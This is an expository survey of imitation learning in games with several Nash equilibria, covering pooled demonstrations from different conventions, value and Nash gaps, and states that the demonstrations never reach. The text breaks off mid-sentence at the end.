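# Imitation learning in games with several Nash equilibria

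## Games, equilibria and learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a program learns how to act from recorded examples of someone else acting, without a score for how well it is doing. It suits tasks such as driving, where examples are plentiful and a sensible score is hard to write down. Much of the theory concerns one learner copying one expert. When several experts share an environment, each one's best choice depends on what the others do, so competent behaviour means being in equilibrium with the others. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and a recording of experts at play may not show which one they were playing.

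### Games and equilibria

In a normal-form game, all players choose an action at the same time, and the combination of actions determines what each player gets. *An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2004) defines such a game by a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the combinations of actions. Below, numerical payoffs represent these preferences. In the driving game, two drivers approach each other and each picks a side of the road. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

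| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the others' given strategies. Hunting stag is a best response if the other hunter does so with probability at least 3/4, since its expected payoff is then at least 4 × 3/4 = 3. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash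 equilibrium, provided players may randomise.

Both games above have three Nash equilibria. In the driving game they are both-left, both-right, and a mixed equilibrium in which each driver flips a fair coin and earns 1/2 on average. In the stag hunt they are both-stag, both-hare, and a mixed equilibrium in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4 and earns 3 on average. When a group has settled on one of several equilibria, that choice is its convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) give the side of the road as one example in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*.

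Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently. Correlated equilibrium drops that requirement. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes it through private suggestions: chance draws a combination of actions, each player hears only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. For two players, write $p(a,b)$ for the probability of the combination $(a,b)$ and $u_1$ for the first player's payoff. The condition on the first player is

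$$\sum_b p(a,b)\,\big[u_1(a,b)-u_1(a',b)\big]\ \ge 0 \quad\text{for every suggested } a \text{ and alternative } a',$$

and the second player's is the mirror image. A public coin that sends both drivers left on heads and both right on tails satisfies it. Each driver earns 1 every time, which independent coin flips cannot achieve.

Any weighted average of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not such averages. Aumann's example is a game of chicken in which two players who yield get 6 each, a player who yields alone gets 2 while the other gets 7, and two who refuse to yield get nothing. If each of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields is suggested with probability 1/3, each player's expected payoff is 5. A player told to yield expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from refusing, so it is better to follow the suggestion. No average of the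 game's Nash equilibria gives both players 5.

### Games that unfold over time

Driving involves a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. The standard model of such a series for a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes. At each step the agent sees a state and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state whose probabilities depend only on the previous state and action. The agent aims to maximise its total reward over the long run.

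A Markov game puts several players into that model. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each of $n$ players, a rule giving the probabilities of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, a reward function $r_i$ for each player, a starting distribution over states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Player $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The joint policy $\pi$ collects all of these, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone's policy except player $i$'s. The value of the game to player $i$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

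$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

When the other players' policies are fixed, player $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. A best response is an optimal policy in that process, and a Nash equilibrium is again a set of independent policies that are best responses to one another. Every finite discounted Markov game ("stochastic game" is the older name) has a Nash equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits the proof to Shapley for two-player zero-sum games and to Fink for games with any number of players and any rewards.

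In defining equilibrium, Bergerault and colleagues measure value from the starting distribution, so a player's policy in a state that play never reaches matters only if some player could get there by deviating. Lerer and Peysakhovich use a stricter definition, which requires each policy to be a best response from every state.

### Three ways to imitate

In the usual set-up, the learner receives a batch of trajectories (sequences of states and joint actions) that experts generated while playing an equilibrium $\pi^E$. The learner does not see the rewards, and it may or may not know the transition dynamics. In the non-interactive version it has only the batch, while in the interactive version it can visit states it chooses and ask what the experts would do there.

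The assumption that the experts were in equilibrium needs justification. Aumann observed that in a two-person game, one player has reason to play their part of an equilibrium only if they believe the other will, and that belief makes sense only if the other believes the same of them, so the reasoning is circular. The assumption seems safest for groups with a settled practice, which is how Lerer and Peysakhovich justify it. It can also be weakened by supposing that experts play a noisy equilibrium, in which they sometimes make mistakes.

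**Behavioural cloning** treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: the state is the input and the expert's action is the label. When the states are few enough to list, it comes down to counting. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, write the learned policy as

$$\hat\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\ \text{ if } N(s)>0,\qquad \hat\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_i|}\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

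where $N(s)$ counts the appearances of state $s$ in the data, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the player took action $a$ there, and $|\mathcal{A}_i|$ is the number of actions available. A driver who kept left on 90 of 100 visits to a junction yields a policy that keeps left there with probability 0.9. The second half of the formula is a uniform guess. It fills the gap with something, but nothing in the data supports it. Cloning each player separately also guarantees that the learned policies are independent of one another, as a Nash equilibrium requires, at the price of discarding any correlation between the experts' actions.

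**Inverse reinforcement learning** looks for rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, then trains a policy on those rewards. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) explain in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* why many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, even with one agent. Rewards along paths the expert never took can be almost anything, as long as those paths come out worse than the expert's own. An all-zero reward also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Researchers therefore add a preference for some reward functions over others, for instance by allowing only weighted sums of chosen features. Both steps are harder in a game, because the method must find a reward function for every player, and training on the recovered rewards may lead to an equilibrium other than the one the experts played.

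**Adversarial imitation** skips the explicit search for rewards and tries to make the learner's behaviour indistinguishable from the experts'. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the two apart while the policy learns to fool it. The quantity that the method matches is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a joint policy visits each state, or each state and joint action:

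$$\mu_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s),\qquad \rho_\pi(s,a)=\mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

A player's value is the average reward under $\rho_\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two joint policies with the same $\rho$ are therefore worth the same to every player under any rewards, which makes $\rho$ an attractive target. Song and colleagues extended the method from one agent to several, with a discriminator for each player. Their theory compares the experts' play with play in which one learned policy joins the remaining experts. That comparison needs the experts' policies, which the learner doesn't have, so the working algorithm compares the experts with a team of only learned policies.

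### The value gap and the Nash gap

Suppose a learner has produced a joint policy $\pi$. One way to grade it is to let everyone follow it and see who ends up worse off than under the experts. The value gap is the largest such loss:

$$\mathrm{ValueGap}(\pi)=\max_i\big(V_i(\pi^E)-V_i(\pi)\big).$$

The other way is to ask whether anyone would want to abandon it. The Nash gap is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone:

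$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi)=\max_i\Big(\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\Big).$$

It is zero exactly when $\pi$, a set of independent policies, is a Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and colleagues, who work mainly with two-player zero-sum games, add the two players' gains instead of taking the larger. Their sum can be up to twice the value defined here, and both are zero for the same policies.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice between the two with a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from an earlier version of itself. If drivers obey blindly, a value gap of zero means that no driver is worse off than before. But drivers may not obey, and then the app's designers need to know how much a driver could save by ignoring it. Tang and colleagues measure this by the regret gap, which is the largest gain from deviating from the learner's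 policy minus the largest gain from deviating from the experts' policy. The second term is zero when the experts are in exact equilibrium. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) traces the regret gap as a goal for imitation to earlier work by Waugh and colleagues on normal-form games, and credits Tang and colleagues with extending it to Markov games.

A learner can do well on one gap and badly on the other, as two small games show. In the driving game, if both experts keep left and the learner outputs two fair coin flips, the Nash gap is zero because the coin flips are an equilibrium, but each driver loses 1/2 compared with the experts. The reverse happens in the prisoner's dilemma in Aumann's paper, where mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each player 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets nothing. The experts defect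 because that is the only equilibrium. A learner that outputs mutual cooperation makes both players better off, so its value gap is −1, but its Nash gap is 4.

The theory handles the value gap far better. With rewards between −1 and 1, Bergerault and colleagues give two standard bounds,

$$\mathrm{ValueGap}(\pi)\le \frac{n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ValueGap}(\pi)\le\frac{\epsilon_\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

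Here the cloning error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the absolute difference between learned and expert action probabilities for the worst-copied player, summed over actions and averaged over the states the experts visit. The other error, $\epsilon_\rho$, is the total absolute difference between the two occupancy measures. Both bounds go to zero as the imitation becomes exact, but the first is loose. For two players and $\gamma=0.99$, it equals 20,000 times the cloning error. Neither gap can exceed $2/(1-\gamma)=200$, so the first bound is informative only when the cloning error is below 0.01. The Nash gap has no comparable general bound, and even a perfect match with the experts' behaviour need not give an equilibrium.

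*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) finds a similar split in mean-field games, which have so many players that each responds only to the distribution of the population. Copying the experts' actions is enough to match their rewards. But the bound on the learner's distance from equilibrium grows exponentially with the length of the game with behavioural cloning, and polynomially with adversarial training.

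### When having several solutions does no harm

A single agent can also have many optimal policies, but they all attain the same maximum value, so a learner loses nothing by settling on a different one from the expert. Song and colleagues note that a bonus for randomness selects a single optimal policy, since the set of optimal policies is convex. The set of Nash equilibria of a game need not be convex, so they had to assume a unique equilibrium for their multi-agent theorem.

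Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are nearly as forgiving. Let $u(x,y)$ be the payoff to the first player, who wants it high while the second wants it low, and take any two equilibria $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$. Then

$$u(x,y)\ \ge\ u(x',y)\ \ge\ u(x',y')\ \ge\ u(x,y')\ \ge\ u(x,y).$$

The first and third steps hold because the first player cannot gain by switching strategies, and the others hold because the second player cannot. The chain ends where it began, so all four numbers are equal. The two equilibria therefore have the same value, and the crossed pairs $(x,y')$ and $(x',y)$ are equilibria as well. In *Zero Sum Games*, Rubinstein (2005) reaches the same result by showing that equilibrium strategies are exactly those that maximise a player's worst-case payoff. The argument carries over to Markov games with policies in place of strategies. Lerer and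 Peysakhovich use this property to explain why a program can train for Go against copies of itself and then face a human champion: if training converges to an equilibrium, it does not matter which equilibrium the opponent plays.

Nash called this the interchangeability condition and reserved the word "solvable" for games that meet it. One of his examples closely resembles the driving game, with payoffs of 1 for a match and −10 for a mismatch. He listed its three equilibria and marked it "unsolvable". Equilibria can also differ in value, as he had noted a year earlier in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). The restriction to two players is essential. If the driving game gains a third player who has no choices and pays out whatever the drivers earn, the payoffs sum to zero, but the left and right equilibria are still not interchangeable.

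Outside this special class, it is common for equilibria to differ in payoff and for a combination of strategies from different equilibria not to be an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, one equilibrium pays each player 4 and another pays each player 3. If each player follows a different equilibrium, the one who hunts the stag gets nothing. In the driving game, the two pure equilibria are equally good, but the drivers crash if each follows a different one. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible when such a combination is not an equilibrium, and they observed this in a simulated traffic game with ten agents. Separate training runs settled on different sides of the road, and agents that did well with their training partners did worse with agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

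### What demonstrations leave open

A learner in a game of this sort faces three separate ambiguities.

The learner may not know which equilibrium produced the data. The payoff table doesn't help, because it is consistent with all the candidates. More data sometimes helps. Two drivers who always keep left will pass on the left every time, whereas two who each flip a coin to choose a side will do so one time in four, and have about a one in a million chance of doing so ten times in a row. But a recording may also pool drivers from countries with different rules, in which case no single equilibrium produced it.

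The data also don't show what to do in states the experts never visited. If the experts always keep left, they never demonstrate how to respond to an oncoming car in the wrong lane, however many hours the learner watches. In such states, the counting formula assigns equal probability to every action. A player who deviates can steer the game into one of these states.

Experts' equilibrium play may be consistent with more than one set of rewards. For example, both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium of the driving game, but also of a game in which each driver earns 1 for being on the left no matter what the other does. The experts behave identically in both games, and since each game has only one state, there is nothing further to observe. Yet if the other driver moved to the right, the best response would be to follow in the first game and to stay on the left in the second.

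## Demonstrations that come from more than one equilibrium

Suppose a dataset contains clips of two drivers meeting on a narrow road. The clips come from two countries with opposite conventions and are not labeled by country. Let $w$ be the share from the country that keeps left. Every recorded pair plays an equilibrium of the driving game, with no mismatches, and each driver earns 1. A problem arises when a learner treats all the clips as coming from one pair of experts.

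### What cloning makes of pooled data

Each driver keeps left in a share $w$ of the clips, so cloning the drivers separately gives two independent policies that each keep left with probability $w$. They mismatch with probability $2w(1-w)$. This is also the value gap, since a mismatch costs each driver 1. For the Nash gap, take $w\ge 1/2$. Against a cloned partner, a driver who always keeps left earns $w$, while one who follows the cloned policy earns $w^2+(1-w)^2$. The gain from deviating is

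$$w-\big[w^2+(1-w)^2\big]=(1-w)(2w-1).$$

| Share keeping left, $w$ | Cloned drivers match | Value gap | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

With an even split, the clones play the coin-flip equilibrium and earn half the experts' payoff. As $w$ falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the Nash gap shrinks even though the clones' payoff also falls, so anyone who checked only the Nash gap would miss the failure at an even split, where it is worst. More clips don't help, because they only make the estimate of $w$ more precise.

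The bound on the value gap in terms of the cloning error does not help here either. The cloning error is zero when measured for each driver separately, but the bound assumes that one set of independent policies produced the data. No such set produces left-left 70% of the time and right-right the other 30%.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas*, trace the problem to the training objective. If the joint policy is a product of separate policies, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations splits into one problem per player:

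$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]=\sum_i \max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\big].$$

Nothing in player $i$'s problem depends on what the others did in the same clip.

A simple fix is for each player to take their most frequent action. At $w=0.7$ both drivers then go left, which is an equilibrium. This can fail badly with more players. Suppose three flatmates each gain 3 if somebody takes out the rubbish, and whoever does it loses 1. In every pure equilibrium, exactly one of them takes it out. Suppose also that the demonstrations pool records from three flats, with a different role taking out the rubbish in each. Each role then does so in only a third of the records, so every player's most frequent action is to leave the rubbish, and nobody takes it out.

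When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, cloning with a squared-error loss predicts the average action, which for a driver is the middle of the road. *CoDiMAD* (2026), which trains robots to coordinate without communicating, gives an example from a pursuit task. Among the 200 demonstrations closest to one robot's observation, the expert actions formed two clusters, and an ordinary cloned policy output a single action between them. A diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action by removing the noise in steps, produced actions from both clusters. This avoids the averaging but doesn't ensure that two robots sampling separately choose compatible actions. In the driving game, it would only return the learner to the situation in the table above.

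### Giving the players a common signal

The pooled clips match play in a correlated equilibrium where a public coin with bias $w$ determines where both drivers go. A learner can reproduce them exactly if it learns the joint distribution of actions and samples both actions together.

Wang and colleagues do this with a copula, which describes how random quantities depend on one another separately from how each behaves alone. Suppose each driver keeps left when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.7. If the drivers draw separate numbers, they mismatch 42% of the time. If they share one number, they never mismatch, though each still keeps left 70% of the time. The copula is the joint distribution of these numbers, one per player. For continuous actions, with $F_i$ the cumulative distribution of player $i$'s action and $c$ the copula's density, the joint policy is

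$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid s)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\cdot c\big(F_1(a_1\mid s),\dots,F_N(a_N\mid s)\mid s\big).$$

Training fits the individual policies first, then freezes them and fits $c$.

The test closest to pooled conventions used five simulated particles joined by springs, with a hidden switch choosing between two sets of springs at each step. Adding a copula cut the negative log-likelihood of unseen trajectories (lower is better) from 8.99 to 1.26. On records of robot football, it fell from 3.24 to 0.07. These improvements are large, but the experiments did not measure whether any player could gain by deviating. The wrong behaviour can also score better on prediction. Wang and colleagues found that averaging several sampled actions reduced the squared error, but averaging would again put a driver in the middle of the road.

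Deployment is harder because every player needs the same draw from the copula. Wang and colleagues suggest giving all players a fixed list of random seeds in advance. That would work for a fleet of cars under one operator, but not for a single car among vehicles that don't have the list.

Instead of using a shared draw, each agent in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) learns an approximation of the others' policies and conditions its own action on what they may do. Training and execution can then both be decentralised. Wang and colleagues object that each agent still samples alone. In the driving game, the first driver imagines the second going left with probability 0.7 and matches the imagined action. The second driver does the same with a separate draw, so they mismatch 42% of the time, as before.

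Conditioning on another player's action works when the action is visible. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) applies correlated policies to games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, so the follower doesn't have to guess the leader's action. In other settings, players can condition on an outside signal. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Field Correlated Imitation Learning*, study large populations that receive common signals such as public routing recommendations. They build the signal into the equilibrium that the learner tries to recover, and report better results than earlier imitation methods on a real traffic-prediction problem.

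Players who can watch each other may be able to create a signal as they go. *MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) gives each robot its own diffusion policy. The robot observes its surroundings, samples a plan, carries out the first few steps and then plans again. In a hardware test, two arms had to carry a basket past an obstacle, which they could pass on either side, and they succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without communicating. Dong and colleagues credit some of the coordination to joint training with a shared loss. That is doubtful, because the loss is a sum of one term per robot and each robot has its own parameters, so minimising it is the same as training the robots one at a time, as in the likelihood formula above. The coordination more plausibly comes from observing and replanning. If two drivers each started towards a side chosen by coin flip, watched each other, and flipped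 again whenever they disagreed, only one pair in 32 would still disagree after five tries. But they would have to know to choose again after a mismatch, and experts with a settled convention never demonstrate that.

*Coordinated Diffusion* (2026) multiplies together policies learned from single-agent demonstrations and suppresses bad combinations, such as collisions, with a hand-written cost function. This works only if the product of the policies already covers everything the team should do. For the cloned drivers at $w=0.7$, the product gives left-left 49% of the time and right-right 9%. A cost function that rules out mismatches leaves only those two outcomes, in the ratio 49 to 9, so the drivers always match, but the share keeping left rises from 70% to 84%. Writing the cost function also requires knowing which combinations are failures, and demonstrations alone don't show that.

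### A hidden variable for each episode

Each pair of experts keeps to one convention throughout an episode, but a joint policy that depends only on the current state makes a new shared draw at every step, so it may send both cars left at one junction and right at the next. Such a policy can match the pooled occupancy measure exactly and so give each player the experts' average return. But it may not be an equilibrium, since a player may follow a convention now only because of what everyone will do later under it.

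The alternative is to suppose that each episode has a hidden label $k$, which names its equilibrium. With probability $h_k$ the players follow equilibrium $k$ from start to finish, and each acts independently given the state. The probability of the actions in an episode, given the states they occurred in, is then

$$\sum_k h_k\prod_t\prod_i \pi_i^k(a_{i,t}\mid s_t).$$

If the payoffs are known, the game's equilibria are the natural candidates for $k$. Otherwise the learner has to estimate the policies and sort the episodes at the same time.

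How the learner sets $k$ at deployment depends on which players it controls. A learner that controls every player can choose one label in advance and keep it. It then no longer reproduces the mixture of conventions in the demonstrations, but it needs no signal during play. A learner that joins an existing group has to infer the label. Suppose local drivers follow their convention 95% of the time, with independent slips, and the learner starts from the pooled belief that the convention is to drive on the left with probability 0.7. Seeing one car on the right lowers that probability to 11%, and seeing a second lowers it to 0.6%. Inference takes few observations here, but the learner needs to make them before it commits to a side.

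Neural versions of this model replace the label with a vector of hidden numbers. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) analyse where these models lose distinct behaviours. During training, the vector can encode which action the expert took. At deployment there is no expert action, so the model draws the vector from a fixed prior distribution. Training that pulls the vectors too strongly towards the prior removes the information that separates left from right, but if the pull is too weak, samples from the prior may miss the region that represents one of the conventions.

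Policies that turn noise directly into actions have a different problem. Datres and colleagues show that a smooth map cannot give substantial probability to many widely separated actions. The map must either change abruptly or produce some actions in between, so in the steering example some noise values would point the car down the middle. Their analysis covers a single policy, but several players must also agree on the hidden vector or the noise. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) addresses part of this problem by assigning each region of noise to a joint action, such as both-left, instead of assigning regions to each agent's actions separately. The earlier rule of keeping left when a shared number is below 0.7 is a one-dimensional version of this method.

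### Detecting pooled data

All these remedies assume that someone has noticed the pooling. Economists face the same problem when they use records of many local markets to estimate how firms compete, and they have developed tests for pooling.

In their models, each player usually has some private information about their own payoffs, so actions vary from one game to the next even when strategies don't. If that information is independent across players given the observed state, the players' actions are also independent within a single equilibrium. Correlated actions therefore suggest that the data come from more than one equilibrium. In the pooled driving data, the covariance between one driver keeping left and the other doing so is $w-w^2$, which is 0.21 at $w=0.7$ and 0.25 at $w=0.5$. For experts who each choose a side by flipping a coin, it is zero. Cloning gives the same policies for these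 experts as for the pooled data at $w=0.5$, but the covariance distinguishes the two cases.

The formal test comes from de Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*. Their players choose between two actions, and the payoff to a player from the first action depends on how many others choose it. Let $D_i$ be 1 if player $i$ chooses the first action and 0 otherwise. At a given state, compute

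$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_i\sum_{j\ne i}D_j\Big]-\mathbb{E}[D_i]\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\ne i}D_j\Big].$$

The data contain several equilibria exactly when $\Delta_i$ is nonzero for at least one player $i$. The sign of $\Delta_i$ shows whether player $i$ gains or loses when others choose the first action.

The 2011 working-paper version gives the proof. If player $i$ gains when others choose the first action, then in any equilibrium the probability that $i$ chooses it rises with the expected number of others who do. So if $i$ behaves differently in two equilibria, the one with the higher probability for $i$ also has the higher expected number for the others, and pooling the two produces a positive covariance. If $i$ loses when others choose the first action, the same argument gives a negative covariance.

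Some players may do the same thing in every equilibrium. In one of the working paper's examples, the first of three players chooses the first action with probability 0.06 in both equilibria, while the other two players' probabilities swap between 0.78 and 0.01. Cloning the first player from pooled data therefore does no harm, and testing players one at a time can show which ones are safe to clone this way. The paper also applies its method to the timing of commercial breaks on American radio. The results support an earlier finding that stations have stronger incentives to advertise simultaneously during rush hour and in smaller markets.

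Using correlation between players' choices to infer how many equilibria are present requires assuming that private information is independent across players. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (Liu, Vuong and Xu, 2018) points out that real data often contradict the independent choices this assumption implies. It also proves that the model can explain almost any pattern of choices if private information may be correlated in any way. In that case, correlation between choices within a game is not enough on its own to determine the number of equilibria.

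A later test avoids this problem by comparing players across games. De Paula and Tang (2020), in *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types*, pair games whose equilibria are likely to be related, such as two encounters in the same town. Two drivers who meet may both swerve to avoid a pothole that the camera missed, so their actions can be correlated even under one convention. The test therefore compares the first driver in one encounter with the second driver in another. Potholes at different spots are unrelated, but the town's convention is shared, so a correlation between those two drivers points to different conventions in different towns. The test needs a sensible grouping of the games, and it fails if something unrecorded affects driving throughout a town. For games played over time, the paper develops a different method that infers the number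 of equilibria from how earlier states and choices predict later ones.

If the data come with labels such as town or market, there is a more direct check. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016), in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, compare each market's behaviour with the pooled behaviour, using either the players' choices, the transitions between states or the share of time spent in each state. Their tests allow players' actions to be correlated within a period. The tests rejected pooling for data on the US cement industry. But a rejection could mean that the markets played different equilibria, that they played different games, or that the model left out some relevant difference between them.

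### Several equilibria or several games

What the learner should do next depends on which of those explanations is right. Suppose some clips show both cars driving on the left and others show both driving on the right. If the clips differ because there are two conventions, a learner that controls both cars can choose either side. If instead everyone has the same convention, but roadworks outside the camera's view block the left lane in some clips, the recorded actions could be the same as in the first case, yet sending both cars left would sometimes send them into the roadworks.

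Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019), in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, state conditions under which data can separate the two explanations. One example is a school class in which effort pays off more when classmates also work hard. In their numerical version, the same pupils and teaching can produce three equilibria, in which each pupil works hard with probability 0.05, 0.52 or 0.94. A hard-working class may therefore have a better teacher or may just have settled on a better equilibrium.

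Their method first looks for hidden groups in the data without asking what distinguishes them. At each observed state, it treats the distribution of joint actions as a mixture, with players acting independently within each group. For $N$ players with $A$ actions each, the data generally determine the groups' shares and choice probabilities if there are at least three players and no more than

$$A^{\lfloor (N-1)/2\rfloor}$$

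groups, where the brackets mean rounding down. The groups' behaviour must also differ enough for the mixture to be separable. Three players with two actions allow two groups, while five players allow four.

Two players are not enough for this step, however many actions they have. Suppose 60% of clips show both drivers on the left, 20% show both on the right, and 10% show each kind of mismatch. These frequencies could come from a mixture in which 70% of clips are from a group whose drivers keep left 92% of the time and 30% are from a group whose drivers do so 19% of the time. They could also come from a 75% and 25% split, with drivers keeping left 89% and 13% of the time. The four frequencies provide only three independent numbers, while the mixture has five unknowns. Longer episodes can help because they show the same group acting more than once. In the simpler case of a single decision-maker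 with a fixed hidden type, Aguirregabiria and Mira note that three periods are enough to recover each type's choice probabilities.

Next the method recovers each group's payoffs. This requires a variable that directly affects only one player's payoff, such as one firm's local labour costs. When a rival's costs change, the rival behaves differently, and the firm's response shows how much the rival's action affects the firm's own payoff. The researcher must also know the distribution of the players' private information, except for its scale.

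The last step is to compare the groups. If two groups have the same payoffs but behave differently, they are playing different equilibria of one game. If their payoffs differ, the data omit something that affects payoffs. One of the paper's examples has seven groups but four distinct sets of payoffs: three groups share one set, two share another, and the other two each have their own. The data therefore contain four games, two of which appear with more than one equilibrium.

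Between the first two steps, the groups must be matched across states, because the mixture is estimated separately at each state. A wrong match can ruin the payoff estimates. In a numerical example, a player's true payoffs against four combinations of opponents' actions were 6, 2, 2 and −1, but the estimates after a mismatch were −15.1, 11.1, 8.1 and −4.1. Fan, Jiang and Shi (2024), in *Estimation and inference in games of incomplete information with unobserved heterogeneity*, develop a way to choose the correct matching. An imitation learner that fits a separate mixture at every junction faces the same problem, although an episode that passes through several junctions under one convention helps show which groups correspond.

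Imitation learners often can't meet these conditions, because most datasets of demonstrations have no variable known to affect only one player's payoff, and many involve just two players. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that restrictions on payoffs can sometimes make up for having only two players, but their approach still needs such a variable. Without one, a learner may be able to show that its data are mixed but not whether the cause is different conventions or hidden differences in payoffs. If the candidate payoffs are known, it can at least bound what the players earn without assuming how they selected an equilibrium.

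## States that the demonstrations never reach

Even unlimited data from a single equilibrium cover only the states the experts reached. How the experts would have acted in other states can still matter, because it may be the reason they played as they did.

### An entrant who stays out

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that an incumbent firm has to itself. If it enters, the incumbent can fight with a price war or accommodate by sharing the market.

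| Outcome | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 3 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the experts play an equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight if the entrant came in. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent gains nothing by changing its plan because the entrant never enters. Even a million records of this equilibrium would contain only the entrant's decision to stay out, with no record of how the incumbent responds to entry.

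If the incumbent fights with probability $f$, entering is worth $-f+2(1-f)=2-3f$ to the entrant, so staying out is a best response whenever $f$ is at least 2/3. A cloned entrant stays out, as it should. The counting formula has no data on the incumbent's reply, so it defaults to $f=1/2$, which makes entry worth 0.5.

| Learned reply to entry | Value of entering | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always fight | −1 | 0 |
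| Fight with probability 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always accommodate | 2 | 2 |

The value gap is zero in every row because the entrant stays out as long as everyone follows the learned policy, so measuring only payoffs would not reveal any problem.

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. A learner that knew the incumbent's payoffs might fill the gap with the incumbent's best reply to entry, which is to accommodate, since 1 is better than 0. The resulting Nash gap is four times as large as with the coin flip, because the demonstrated equilibrium depends on the incumbent answering entry with the reply that earns it 0. The learner could restore equilibrium by also making the entrant enter, but the incumbent would then earn 1 instead of 3, for a value gap of 2. Under the stricter definition of equilibrium, which requires a best response from every state, the experts'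 behaviour would not be an equilibrium of this game.

A learner that knew the entrant's payoffs could infer more about the incumbent's strategy from the entrant's decision to stay out. If the experts were in equilibrium, the incumbent must fight entry with probability at least 2/3. The exact probability remains unknown, but any value in that range makes staying out a best response for the entrant.

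Imitation learners usually don't know the payoffs, however. Suppose the learner can't tell which of the incumbent's two replies, A and B, is the price war. If it plays A with probability $q$, entering is worth $2-3q$ when A is the price war and $3q-1$ when B is. These two values add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so no rule for choosing $q$ from them can guarantee a Nash gap below 0.5. The coin flip achieves this bound.

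### Why a single agent does not have this problem

A single agent that copies the expert exactly in every state the expert visits will never visit any other state, so its policy elsewhere has no effect. Tang and colleagues show that, with one agent, the regret gap equals the value gap. An agent's regret is the most it can gain by deviating, which is the value of an optimal policy minus the value of its own. The optimal value depends only on the environment, so it cancels when one subtracts the expert's regret from the learner's.

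In a game, the most a deviating player can earn depends on how the others respond, and the learner supplies those responses. The best an entrant can do is 0 against the expert incumbent and 0.5 against the coin-flipping clone. Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three terms. Written for a player $i$ who switches to policy $\pi_i'$, their decomposition is

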